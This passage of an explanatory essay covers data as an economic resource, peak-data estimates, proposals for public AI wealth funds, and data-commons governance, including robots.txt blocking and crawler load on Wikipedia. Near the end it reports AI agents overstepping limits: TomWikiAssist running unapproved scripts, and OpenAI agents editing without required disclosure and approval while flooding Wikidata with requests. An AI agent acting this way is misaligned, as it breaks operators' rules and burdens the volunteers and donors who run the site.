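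The proposal did not become law. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but it covers only personal data. For other data, the government has turned to voluntary sharing through AIKosh, a public dataset platform it opened in March 2025. The committee's idea was much gentler than nationalising an oil field, because the ride-hailing company would have kept its data. The serious objection is that a company that has to hand over its traffic records has less reason to keep collecting them.

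### Keeping data inside borders

If data is national wealth, letting it leave the country looks like a loss. Several governments restrict data exports, though often for other reasons:

| | Main rule | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| India, payments | Payment companies must store records of Indian payments only in India | In force since 2018 |
| India, personal data | Data may go abroad, except where the government forbids it | Rules of November 2025 let the government order designated companies to keep some data at home |
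| China | Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and "important" data in China | In force since 2017; regulators exempted many routine transfers in 2024 |
| United States | Companies may not freely sell or transfer bulk sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries | In force since April 2025 |

In the Twenty Data Measures, China also threatens to respond in kind if foreign countries impose data export controls on it, according to the introduction to a translation of the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Constructing a Basic System for Data* (2022).

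These rules are a weak way to build a domestic AI industry. Moving a foreign card company's records to a server in Mumbai doesn't let an Indian start-up train on them, because the card company still controls access. The better arguments for such rules don't depend on data having economic value. They are that financial supervisors need to inspect payment records and that foreign spies shouldn't be able to buy soldiers' location histories.

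### Peak data

In a talk at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that data, like an oil reserve, might run out. CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* quotes him calling data "the fossil fuel of AI" and saying that "we have but one internet". Training doesn't use text up, but The Decoder suggested that he was worried about the supply of human writing growing much more slowly than computing power.

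How much writing is there? Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the number of pages in Google's index and multiplied by the average amount of text on a page:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ≈ 1.75 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or nearly 2 petabytes

After allowing for uncertainty at each step, they put this at about 510 trillion tokens. Much of it is junk, and they think developers can use only 10 to 40% without harming their models. On the other hand, a model can read the same text several times, which stretches the supply by a factor of two to five. Taking values from the middle of both ranges gives

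510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

which matches their published estimate. Demand was catching up fast. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives 10 trillion × 2.4⁴, or about 330 trillion, so the lines cross in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues gave an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

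Epoch's earlier paper, *Will we run out of ML data?*, was more pessimistic, predicting in 2022 that high-quality text would be exhausted before 2026. The projected date moved later mainly because researchers discovered that carefully filtered web pages could be as good for training as books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The comparison with oil works well here because oil reserves also grow when engineers learn to extract what they used to leave in the ground.

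More recent work refines the value of repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on fresh and repeated text and compared the results. On a second reading, a token was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about

2.7 × (D ÷ N)^0.24

readings, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of weights. At 20 tokens per weight, that is five or six readings. Apertus, with about 214 tokens per weight, could manage nearly ten, if a formula fitted to models some two hundred times smaller still holds at that size.

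But Chai and Xiong also found a limit that supports Sutskever. Repetition enlarges the reserve several times over, but when they held the pool of text and the training method fixed, their fitted model predicted a point beyond which using more compute would make the result worse, whether it was used to train a larger model or to repeat the text more times.

Bytes are a poor measure of a data reserve's usefulness. By the end of June 2026, China had built about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" totaling 1,565 petabytes, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). That is more than 800 times the volume of text on the indexed web, yet China is short of text for training models. The datasets cover fields such as manufacturing, science and health care, so most of the volume is presumably images and measurements. These may be excellent for training models to read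 X-rays or run a factory, but they won't improve a model's written Chinese.

### Old text and new text

Text loses value as it ages, unlike oil, which can sit underground for millions of years and still burn. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on Reddit posts from different periods and tested how well they predicted the next word in current posts. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was worth as much as 50 megabytes of new text, a loss of nearly 10% a year.

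How quickly data loses value depends on its subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) reports a half-life of 3.67 years for posts about the NBA (basketball) and 6.92 years for posts about the NFL (American football). Posts about politics lost half their value in four to five years. Valavi and colleagues also proved that even an unlimited supply of outdated data can be worth less than a limited amount of current data. Their example is using records of how people behaved in the 1960s to predict how people will use the newest iPhone.

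These experiments measured a small model's ability to predict Reddit text, and a chemistry textbook surely goes out of date more slowly. Old writing can also contain information missing from a model's training data, which is why the Tsinghua computer scientist Sun Maosong wants China to digitise its ancient manuscripts. Still, for anything that tracks current behaviour, such as Lee's takeaway orders, a steady flow of new data is worth more than a large stock of old data, and the orders from 2018 are probably not worth much now.

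AI companies also get training data from their own models, a source that Sutskever's fossil fuel comparison leaves out. This works best where a computer can check the answer. A model writes many mathematics problems and solutions, a program discards the ones that fail, and the rest become training data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in a simulated environment, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours. Barber and Denain write that such environments have become central to training the leading models, and they cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year.

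Models can also rewrite human text into new training material, but this risks model collapse, as *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) explains. A model reproduces common patterns better than rare ones, so if each generation is trained on the previous generation's output, the rare patterns gradually disappear. Mixing human text into the training data helps prevent this.

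Even if Villalobos and colleagues are right about when developers will use up public text, their estimates may therefore be a poor guide to when progress will stop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the shortage of good web text held back AI in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Sceptics reply that these techniques work for mathematics and code but will work much less well for jobs where nobody can check the answer automatically. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that much of what experts know exists only in their heads, and that recording it would take months or years.

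Data made by models also crosses borders easily. A developer can train its model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation, and so benefit from data it never had. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did this illicitly with its models. Laws that keep payment records in the country don't prevent this, because the data leaves in the model's answers to customers.

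People who can write a hard task and recognise a good answer are increasingly the scarce ingredient. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world" to hire for his work on attacks against AI systems. China's present policy reflects this better than Lee's slogan did, since it is closer to running a factory than to owning an oil field. Xinhua reports that about 140,000 people in seven pilot cities now label data.

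## Oil revenue as a model for public ownership of AI companies

Alaska and Norway put much of their oil revenue into sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed something similar for AI. Most of these plans would give the public part ownership of AI companies, whereas under a data dividend, companies would pay people for their data.

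### How Alaska and Norway save their oil money

Alaska owns the land under Prudhoe Bay, its largest oil field. Companies lease it from the state and pay a royalty, typically an eighth of the value of the oil. Since 1976 the state constitution has required at least a quarter of the royalties to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. If a barrel is worth $80 at the well, Alaska receives $10 as the owner and saves at least $2.50 of it.

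Alaska's fund invests oil revenue in shares, bonds and property. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) puts the fund's value at $91 billion. The state spends some of the returns on its budget and on a yearly dividend for residents, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. The dividend has been paid since 1982. It reached $3,284 in 2022, fell to $1,000 in 2025 and is $1,200 for 2026.

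Norway set up its fund in 1990. According to the British magazine Prospect, it now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. The government spends part of the returns on the welfare state instead of sending citizens cheques. The fund invests only outside Norway and may not own more than 10% of a company's voting shares. This protects the country from having its savings and its oil income fall sharply at the same time.

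### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, and Gardels quotes the plan at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth by investing in AI companies and other businesses that adopt the technology, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open who would put money into the fund and how the fund would vote its shares. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund.

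OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier suggested a more specific plan, in which large companies would pay an annual tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 5% of each company after two years, 22% after ten and half after 27.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving each existing owner's percentage stake.

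The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. (Apertus, trained with 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall just below that threshold.) Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, which seems very difficult for a company like Google that has built AI into its search engine.

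A seven-member commission would cast the public's votes and choose as many directors as its shares allowed. The president would appoint the members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. In a June survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half the companies' stock, but the bill has not become law.

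In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. GMA Network's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports* adds that OpenAI wanted other leading AI companies to give the same share to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* said none of them had indicated that they would. Donald Trump had said in June that he was exploring ways to give the public a stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as "very preliminary" and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The July reports gave no terms for voting rights.

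### Humanity's knowledge as a public resource

Sanders justifies public ownership by what AI models learn from. His bill's opening findings amount to this argument:

1. The public should get a share of any wealth that comes from a public resource.
2. AI gets its economic value from humanity's collective knowledge, including books, songs, journalism and computer code.
3. That knowledge is a public resource.

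Therefore the public should share in the wealth that AI generates.

Paying everyone the same amount avoids the main difficulty with paying writers a royalty for training data, which is that nobody can tell how much each writer contributed. Altman agrees about where the models came from. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from Sanders's office quotes him as saying that they were trained on the "collective experience, knowledge, [and] learnings of humanity".

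The third premise is the doubtful one. Alaska's oil is a public resource because the state legally owns it. Knowledge is public in the looser sense that anyone can learn from it, but authors and publishers own much of the text that contains it. Sanders also writes in the findings that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people. If so, the companies owe those people compensation, and a novelist has a bigger claim than a neighbour who has never published anything. Equal payments make sense if the public owned the material, but not if the companies stole it from particular people.

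Humanity also includes the 96% of people who live outside the United States, but Sanders's fund would pay only Americans. Writers in Brazil would receive nothing, even though more than half of the web is in languages other than English. Alaska can reasonably pay only Alaskans because the oil belongs to Alaska, but Sanders needs another reason to pay only Americans. The obvious one is that Congress can tax American companies and spend the proceeds on Americans, but that reason applies equally to any other industry.

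Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned, whereas Sanders would force private companies to hand over shares. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, considers the objection legitimate. It defeats the argument that the reason Alaskans are owed a share of their oil also entitles the public to a share of AI companies.

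Cato's objection doesn't show that the government has no right to take the money. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, in addition to what it earns from its own stakes in the fields, and governments tax many things they have never owned. Sanders's bill is also written as a tax. Its supporters therefore have to argue that it is a good tax, and the comparison with oil does little to support that. OpenAI's offer of 5% avoids Cato's objection in a different way, because the company would be giving the shares voluntarily.

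Oil also differs from training data because selling it uses it up, whereas a book is unchanged after a model is trained on it. Later Alaskans can't sell the oil that Alaska sells now, so it is fair to save some of the money for them. An AI fund could still be worth having, particularly if AI replaces many workers, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for a depleted resource.

### Royalties and shares

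An oil royalty is a payment on production. Alaska gets a $10 royalty on an $80 barrel even if the oil company loses money that year. A shareholder gets cash only when the company pays a dividend or the shareholder sells shares, and an AI company that spends all its revenue on chips may pay no dividend for years.

The closest thing to a royalty on AI would be a tax on tokens, which Axios mentions as one alternative to public ownership. At 10 cents per million tokens, a rate chosen only for illustration, a tax on Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month would raise

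3.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁶ × $0.10 = $320 million a month

or about $11 a year for each American, assuming that Google carried on as before. That assumption is generous, since 10 cents would be a heavy tax on the cheapest models, and many of those tokens go to users abroad. But the money would arrive whether or not Google made a profit on them.

Shares let their owner benefit if the company grows. The government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Axios reports that the shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026. With a royalty on Intel's chips instead, the government would have missed most of that gain.

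Unlike an oil royalty, which takes a share of what is extracted, Sanders's version would take part of what investors put into a company. Whenever an AI company issued more shares, the Treasury would receive an equal number for free. If a company already half owned by the public sold $1 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre, the Treasury would get another $1 billion of shares at the existing owners' expense. The Treasury, as one of those owners, would bear half of that cost, and the private owners would bear the other $500 million. AI companies would probably borrow more instead of selling shares, or build less.

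### What each resident would receive

Five percent of OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion is $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million residents. A fund that paid out 4% annually would give each resident about $5 a year.

The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* estimates that 5% of all the large AI-related companies would be worth about $800 billion. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values his proposed fund at $7 trillion.

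| | Size of fund | Per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5, at 4% |
| 5% of all large AI companies | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94, at 4% |
| Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030, at 5% |
| Alaska's fund | $91 billion | about $123,000 | $1,200 for 2026 |

Alaska's fund is only about twice the size of the proposed OpenAI stake, but Alaska has only about 740,000 residents. A 5% payout from its fund comes to more than $6,000 per resident, most of which can go to the state budget. Sanders's office promises more than $1,000 for everyone, which would use up nearly all of the proposed fund's payout and leave little for health care, education and housing until the companies grew.

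Sanders's $1,030 per resident also depends on the fund having enough cash. A 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and under the bill no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Large American companies typically pay dividends of little more than 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per resident. The commission could choose to sell shares to make up the difference, but it would lose shareholder votes with every sale.

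Sanders's office claims that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would not lose any money spent on the shares. But if the companies lost half their value, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and the payments would halve, after people might have come to rely on them.

Neither plan could replace much of what American workers earn. They earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so even the full $350 billion would cover only about 3% of that.

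### Votes over training and release

A share of AI companies' profits wouldn't necessarily give the public any say over which models the companies train or release. The US government's stake in Intel, for example, came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most questions. On similar terms, a 5% stake in OpenAI would give the public a share of the profits but little influence over the company. Even with full voting rights, a 5% shareholder can't block much.

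Sanders's bill would give the public real power over AI companies. The Treasury would receive half of each class of shares, so founders couldn't keep control by holding a special class with extra votes. The public's directors could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

Half of the votes is enough to block a decision but usually not enough to force one through. An evenly split board could block a large training run, for example, if the run needed its approval. It would have more trouble making unwilling managers spend money on safety research. Directors also depend on managers for information, and shareholders don't normally vote on releasing a model.

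The US government can already stop AI companies from releasing models. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals, and later that month OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The government owned no shares in either company. A regulator with the legal power and enough expert staff can do most of what a public director could do, and its rules also apply to companies too small for a public fund to own.

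### When the regulator is also an owner

Public ownership could weaken regulation, because strict rules might reduce the value of the public's shares. Prospect suggests that Altman may think giving up a 5% stake is worthwhile if it protects OpenAI from rules that would slow it down. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. News of the offer came within days of the GPT-5.6 delay, but Altman had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, so the delay can't have been the original reason.

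Prospect cites Norway, which still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic, as evidence that states go easy on industries that pay them. This is suggestive, but a country with oil has reasons to drill even without a fund. Denmark, which earns far less from oil, stopped offering new licences in 2020, perhaps because it had less to lose. But Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore platforms since 1991, so oil money hasn't prevented it from regulating the industry.

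A more worrying example comes from the United States, where until 2010 one federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected royalties from offshore drilling and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers that year, a presidential commission found that raising revenue had become the agency's dominant aim. The government split up the agency, and the officials who collect the money no longer enforce the safety rules.

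How much the conflict matters depends on how much money is involved. A 4% payout on 5% of OpenAI is $1.7 billion a year, a tiny share of a federal budget of about $7 trillion. The federal government also takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it already has an interest in AI companies being profitable. Sanders's fund would have much more at stake. If a strict safety rule reduced AI share prices by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and each resident's annual payment would eventually fall by about $100.

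People notice when their dividends are cut. Alaska's governor Bill Walker roughly halved the state's oil-fund dividend in 2016 to help balance the budget, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising to restore it. Alaskans were defending their payments rather than the oil companies. With an AI fund, it would be harder to defend the payments without also defending AI companies, because the payments would depend on those companies' share prices.

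Sanders answers that the commission could use its votes to restrain AI companies. The bill includes some sensible protections. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving, they would have to publish their votes, and nobody could use the fund to bail out a failing company. Commissioners would have a duty to keep the fund solvent but no duty to maximize its returns. However, Congress would supply the lists of candidates and decide how to spend the payout, so the people choosing the commissioners would have a strong interest in high share prices.

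Norway reduces this conflict by investing the money in thousands of foreign companies. According to The Fulcrum, the returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil profits do, which should make it easier for Norway to restrict drilling. An AI fund could do the same by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of investments, as OpenAI's April proposal would allow, but it would then have few votes in any AI company. Sanders's brake works only if the public keeps its half of the shares, which would also make the public dependent on AI profits.

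## Data as a commons

People who call data a commons care about who keeps humanity's writing available, who may use it and what they owe in return. They care less about sharing out the money that AI companies make from it, as a sovereign wealth fund would. The ecologist Garrett Hardin used "commons" to mean a pasture that nobody governed, while the political scientist Elinor Ostrom used it to mean one that its users governed themselves, and the two meanings lead to very different policies.

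### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), Hardin imagined herders sharing a pasture that is open to all. Suppose ten herders are each deciding whether to add a cow. Each added cow is worth $100 to its owner, but it eats grass that the other cows need, which costs every herder $20. The owner gains $80 overall, so he adds the cow. If all ten do this, each gains $100 and loses 10 × $20 = $200, which leaves him $100 poorer. Any herder who alone had held back would have lost even more.

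Ostrom recalls in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* that Hardin thought the herders sharing a pasture were trapped and needed a solution from outside. In his view, either someone had to divide the pasture into private plots or a government had to limit the number of cows.

Ostrom's reply was that real pastures are rarely open to all. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared alpine meadow than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke it and kept half the money. Ostrom collected many such cases, including fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of them centuries old. She found no single rule that always worked, but the arrangements that lasted tended to share eight features:

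1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is related to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who check on the resource and its users answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
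8. In a large system, small groups govern themselves within bigger ones.

Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that failed commons usually lack these features. This pattern comes from case studies and doesn't prove that adding the features would rescue a failing commons.

Data, unlike pasture, isn't rival, so it isn't obvious that these ideas apply to it. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom addressed this problem in a 2007 book on knowledge. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, summarises their answer: copying knowledge takes nothing away from it, but the machines that store it can become congested, and the people who check and organise it have limited time.

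### What AI companies can use up

The upkeep of websites is the clearest case. Wikipedia keeps copies of popular pages on servers near its readers, which makes them cheap to deliver. AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, also read the obscure pages, and those requests more often go to the main data centres. According to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia* (2025), bots account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, then, a bot causes

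(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

times as much expensive traffic as a person. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* reports that bandwidth has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, trace much of the growth in demand to the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons.

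AI companies' crawling of Wikipedia resembles the overgrazing in Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", because each company gets the whole benefit of its crawl while Wikipedia's donors pay for the servers. Unlike Hardin's pasture, however, Wikipedia's server capacity can be expanded with more money. Much of the crawling is also unnecessary, because Wikipedia already offers its text as a bulk download. Since text is nonrival, every AI company could use the same copy.

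People's willingness to publish could decline too. If readers get answers from an AI system, fewer visit the site the answers came from, and fewer become editors or donors. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study of 900 Americans' browsing in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. Some of that gap may exist because summaries appear on questions that need no further reading. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington paper found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia, a loss of about 5% of visits from search, though Google disputes the measure.

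Neither study counted contributions, but Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs did so for the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. In 2024 they found that activity had fallen by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese forums whose users had less access to it. Most of the programmers who posted less had probably found a quicker way to get answers and weren't withholding their knowledge in protest, so paying or crediting them more prominently might not bring them back.

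The quality of the web is the third thing at risk. In 2024, Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a database of how often people use different words, because machine-written text had made the web a poor record of human language. AI developers who train on such text risk model collapse. Limiting crawlers would not prevent this damage, because it comes from what people publish.

### The audit of 14,000 websites

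Many website owners have responded by shutting crawlers out, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should not visit. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) measured the use of robots.txt against AI. The study was done for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from.

They started with three open collections of training text, all drawn from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. They took the 2,000 web domains that supplied the most text to each collection, about 3,950 in total, and added 10,000 chosen at random from those that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive to recover monthly versions of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely barred at least one of the AI companies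 or web archives they tracked.

The restricted share of text in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The increase came after OpenAI and Google introduced separately named AI crawlers, which site owners could block specifically.

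The figures for the largest sites can mislead because they count a site as restricted even if it blocks only OpenAI. Among the largest sites in one collection, owners had barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text but Meta from 4.1%. Longpre and colleagues also found that terms of service restricted 45% of that collection, and that a site's terms often contradicted its robots.txt.

They forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4% of all the text by April 2025. A later count by other researchers shows that blocking remained common, but it can't be used to test the forecast because it covers websites, not the amount of text on them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. About 4% blocked Google's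 ordinary search crawler.

A robots.txt file is a request, and the law doesn't generally force anyone to obey it. It also doesn't affect older copies. One of the three collections dates from April 2019, and anyone can still download it.

Blocking harms people who have nothing to do with AI companies. The largest sites barred Common Crawl, which many academics use, from 13.3% of their text, the same share as for Anthropic. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) reports that news publishers' defences against bots hinder archivists, and that the social network X began charging for automated access that researchers had relied on. The legal scholar Michael Heller called the opposite of Hardin's problem a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which so many owners can refuse permission that a useful resource goes to waste. Data doesn't wear out, so underuse is arguably a bigger danger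 than overuse for old text, though not for the servers that hold it.

### Who sets the rules, and who can enforce them

Several proposals try to find something between a free-for-all and a locked gate. They differ most in who can enforce the rules.

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed data trusts in 2019. People would transfer their rights over their data to a trustee with a legal duty to act in their interest. Different trusts would offer different terms, and people could move from one to another. Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland modelled the data cooperative on the credit union. Its members own the organisation, vote on its rules and share what it earns.

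Both forms of organisation give people more bargaining power than they have alone, but neither protects members from what outsiders' data reveals about them.

Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose licences let people share their work freely, began with a much lighter approach. In June 2025 it proposed CC Signals, a set of standard preferences that data owners could attach to their data. Under some of the draft options, an AI company might have to contribute money or help in kind, or use the data only in open-source models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Creative Commons hoped that shared norms would persuade companies to comply, although its general counsel, Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, conceded that a single preference was "inconsequential in the machine age".

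By April 2026, Creative Commons had changed its mind. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports feedback that preferences without enforcement don't shift power. Stricter copyright licences wouldn't solve the problem, because a licence condition matters only where the law requires permission. Hollich's *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (2026) lists rulings in the United States, India and the European Union that allow training on copyrighted work, and one American ruling against it, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. She warns that restrictive licences mostly hinder human users.

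CC Signals is becoming a contract. *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026) describes a standard agreement for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, with a test version due in early 2027. The Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and the Munch Museum were among those who helped refine it in November. A contract can bind a company even where copyright law would let it train for free, but it binds only those who sign. A company that dislikes the terms can still collect the pages one at a time or get a copy from somebody else, so an organisation's bargaining power comes from the convenience of its bulk download.

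The European Union's "common European data spaces" are named like commons but depend on legislation. The most developed is the European Health Data Space. Its regulation took effect in March 2025, and most of its rules on research use will apply from 2029. Hospitals and other holders will have to make health records available for approved purposes, which include training medical AI. Researchers and companies will apply to a public body in each country for a permit, then work on the records inside a secure system without removing personal data. Patients can opt out.

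| | Members | Who sets the rules | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | People who transfer rights over their data | The founders in the trust's terms, then the trustee | The trustee against users of the data; members against the trustee, in court |
| Data cooperative | People who pool their data | The members, by vote | The cooperative, through its contracts |
| CC Signals | Organisations that hold collections | Creative Commons drafts; each organisation decides whether to use it | The organisation, against companies that sign |
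| European Health Data Space | Holders of health records and approved users | EU legislators and national authorities | National authorities, which can withdraw permits and impose fines |

Garrido-Merchán would call only some of these a commons. His definition requires a community to govern the resource under rules it sets itself, which includes cooperatives but excludes the Health Data Space. His taxonomy sorts such institutions by what they share (data, compute, models, knowledge and methods of evaluation, or energy) and by which of Ostrom's eight principles they apply. He finds ten recurring types of institution among the forty possible combinations. Graduated sanctions are among the weakest areas, because most of these institutions can do little to a member who misbehaves except expel them.

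He also argues that a commons lasts only if it covers several resources at once, because a cooperative with data but no chips depends on whoever owns the chips. The reasoning is sensible, but there is little evidence that such commons last. He acknowledges that his ratings are his own judgements. A leading example, the openly built language model BLOOM, dates from 2022, while the villages Ostrom studied had followed their rules for centuries.

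### Wikipedia and the crawlers

Wikipedia is probably the best-governed commons on the web, at least as far as its editors are concerned. Volunteers write the articles and most of the rules, while the Wikimedia Foundation, a charity, runs the servers. Most of Ostrom's principles hold for the editors and fail, wholly or partly, for AI companies:

| Principle | People who edit | Companies that crawl |
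|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Holds: permissions define what each editor may do | Fails: anyone may copy the text, and crawlers can hide their owners |
| Use matched to contribution | Holds: editors supply the work | Partly: some companies pay for a high-volume feed, others leave donors with the bill |
| Collective choice | Holds: editors write most policies | Fails: editors have no vote on how companies crawl or train |
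| Monitoring | Holds: anyone can inspect the history of edits | Partly: the Foundation sees requests but not always who sent them |
| Graduated sanctions | Holds: warnings, then temporary or permanent blocks | Partly: limits and blocks, which disguised crawlers can evade |
| Quick settlement of disputes | Holds: discussion pages and elected arbitrators | Fails: private negotiation or a lawsuit |
| Freedom to make rules | Holds | Partly: courts may allow training whatever the editors want |
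| Groups within groups | Holds: each language edition has its own rules | Fails: no wider body can bind the crawlers |

Two events in 2026 show the difference. In March, Wikipedia adopted a policy against using language models to write articles. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that Wikipedia's editors also indefinitely blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for running unapproved scripts, and that the agent's operator complained of an "overreaction". The editors could see what the agent had changed, and had a rule against it and a penalty to apply.

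The Foundation took months to uncover the other case. In October it reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit pages without the disclosure and approval that Wikipedia requires of bots. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, when half of outside queries to Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, timed out (Novaknown, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*, 2026). The Foundation found no sign that the agents had stolen anything.

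The governance of Wikipedia's servers failed, though its text was undamaged, largely because the Wikimedia Foundation couldn't tell who was using the servers. The Foundation now wants AI companies to run systems that website owners can easily identify. A law requiring operators to identify their crawlers would help Wikipedia set boundaries, monitor use and impose sanctions. It would also leave Wikipedia free to set its own terms, which is closer to Ostrom's idea of a government's role than to Hardin's.

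### Open data and the largest AI companies

A well-kept data commons might still do little to control advanced AI. Anyone can download an open collection of text, but training on it is expensive. The Apertus training run took about 6 million GPU-hours. At €2 per GPU-hour, the rate another open project used, that is €12 million, not counting any failures. Most universities can't afford even one such run, while Google can afford many. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as free-riding, in which the organisations with the most resources gain the most from shared data and contribute the least to its upkeep.

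Closing the data would probably make the imbalance between large and small developers worse. Large companies can buy access, and some news sites already block every popular AI crawler except the one run by a company that has licensed their content. A small developer that loses the open web may have nothing to replace it with. Open data helps both, but it gives the public no say over what they build. Publicly owned computers could help with the cost of training, but they wouldn't restrain the largest companies either.

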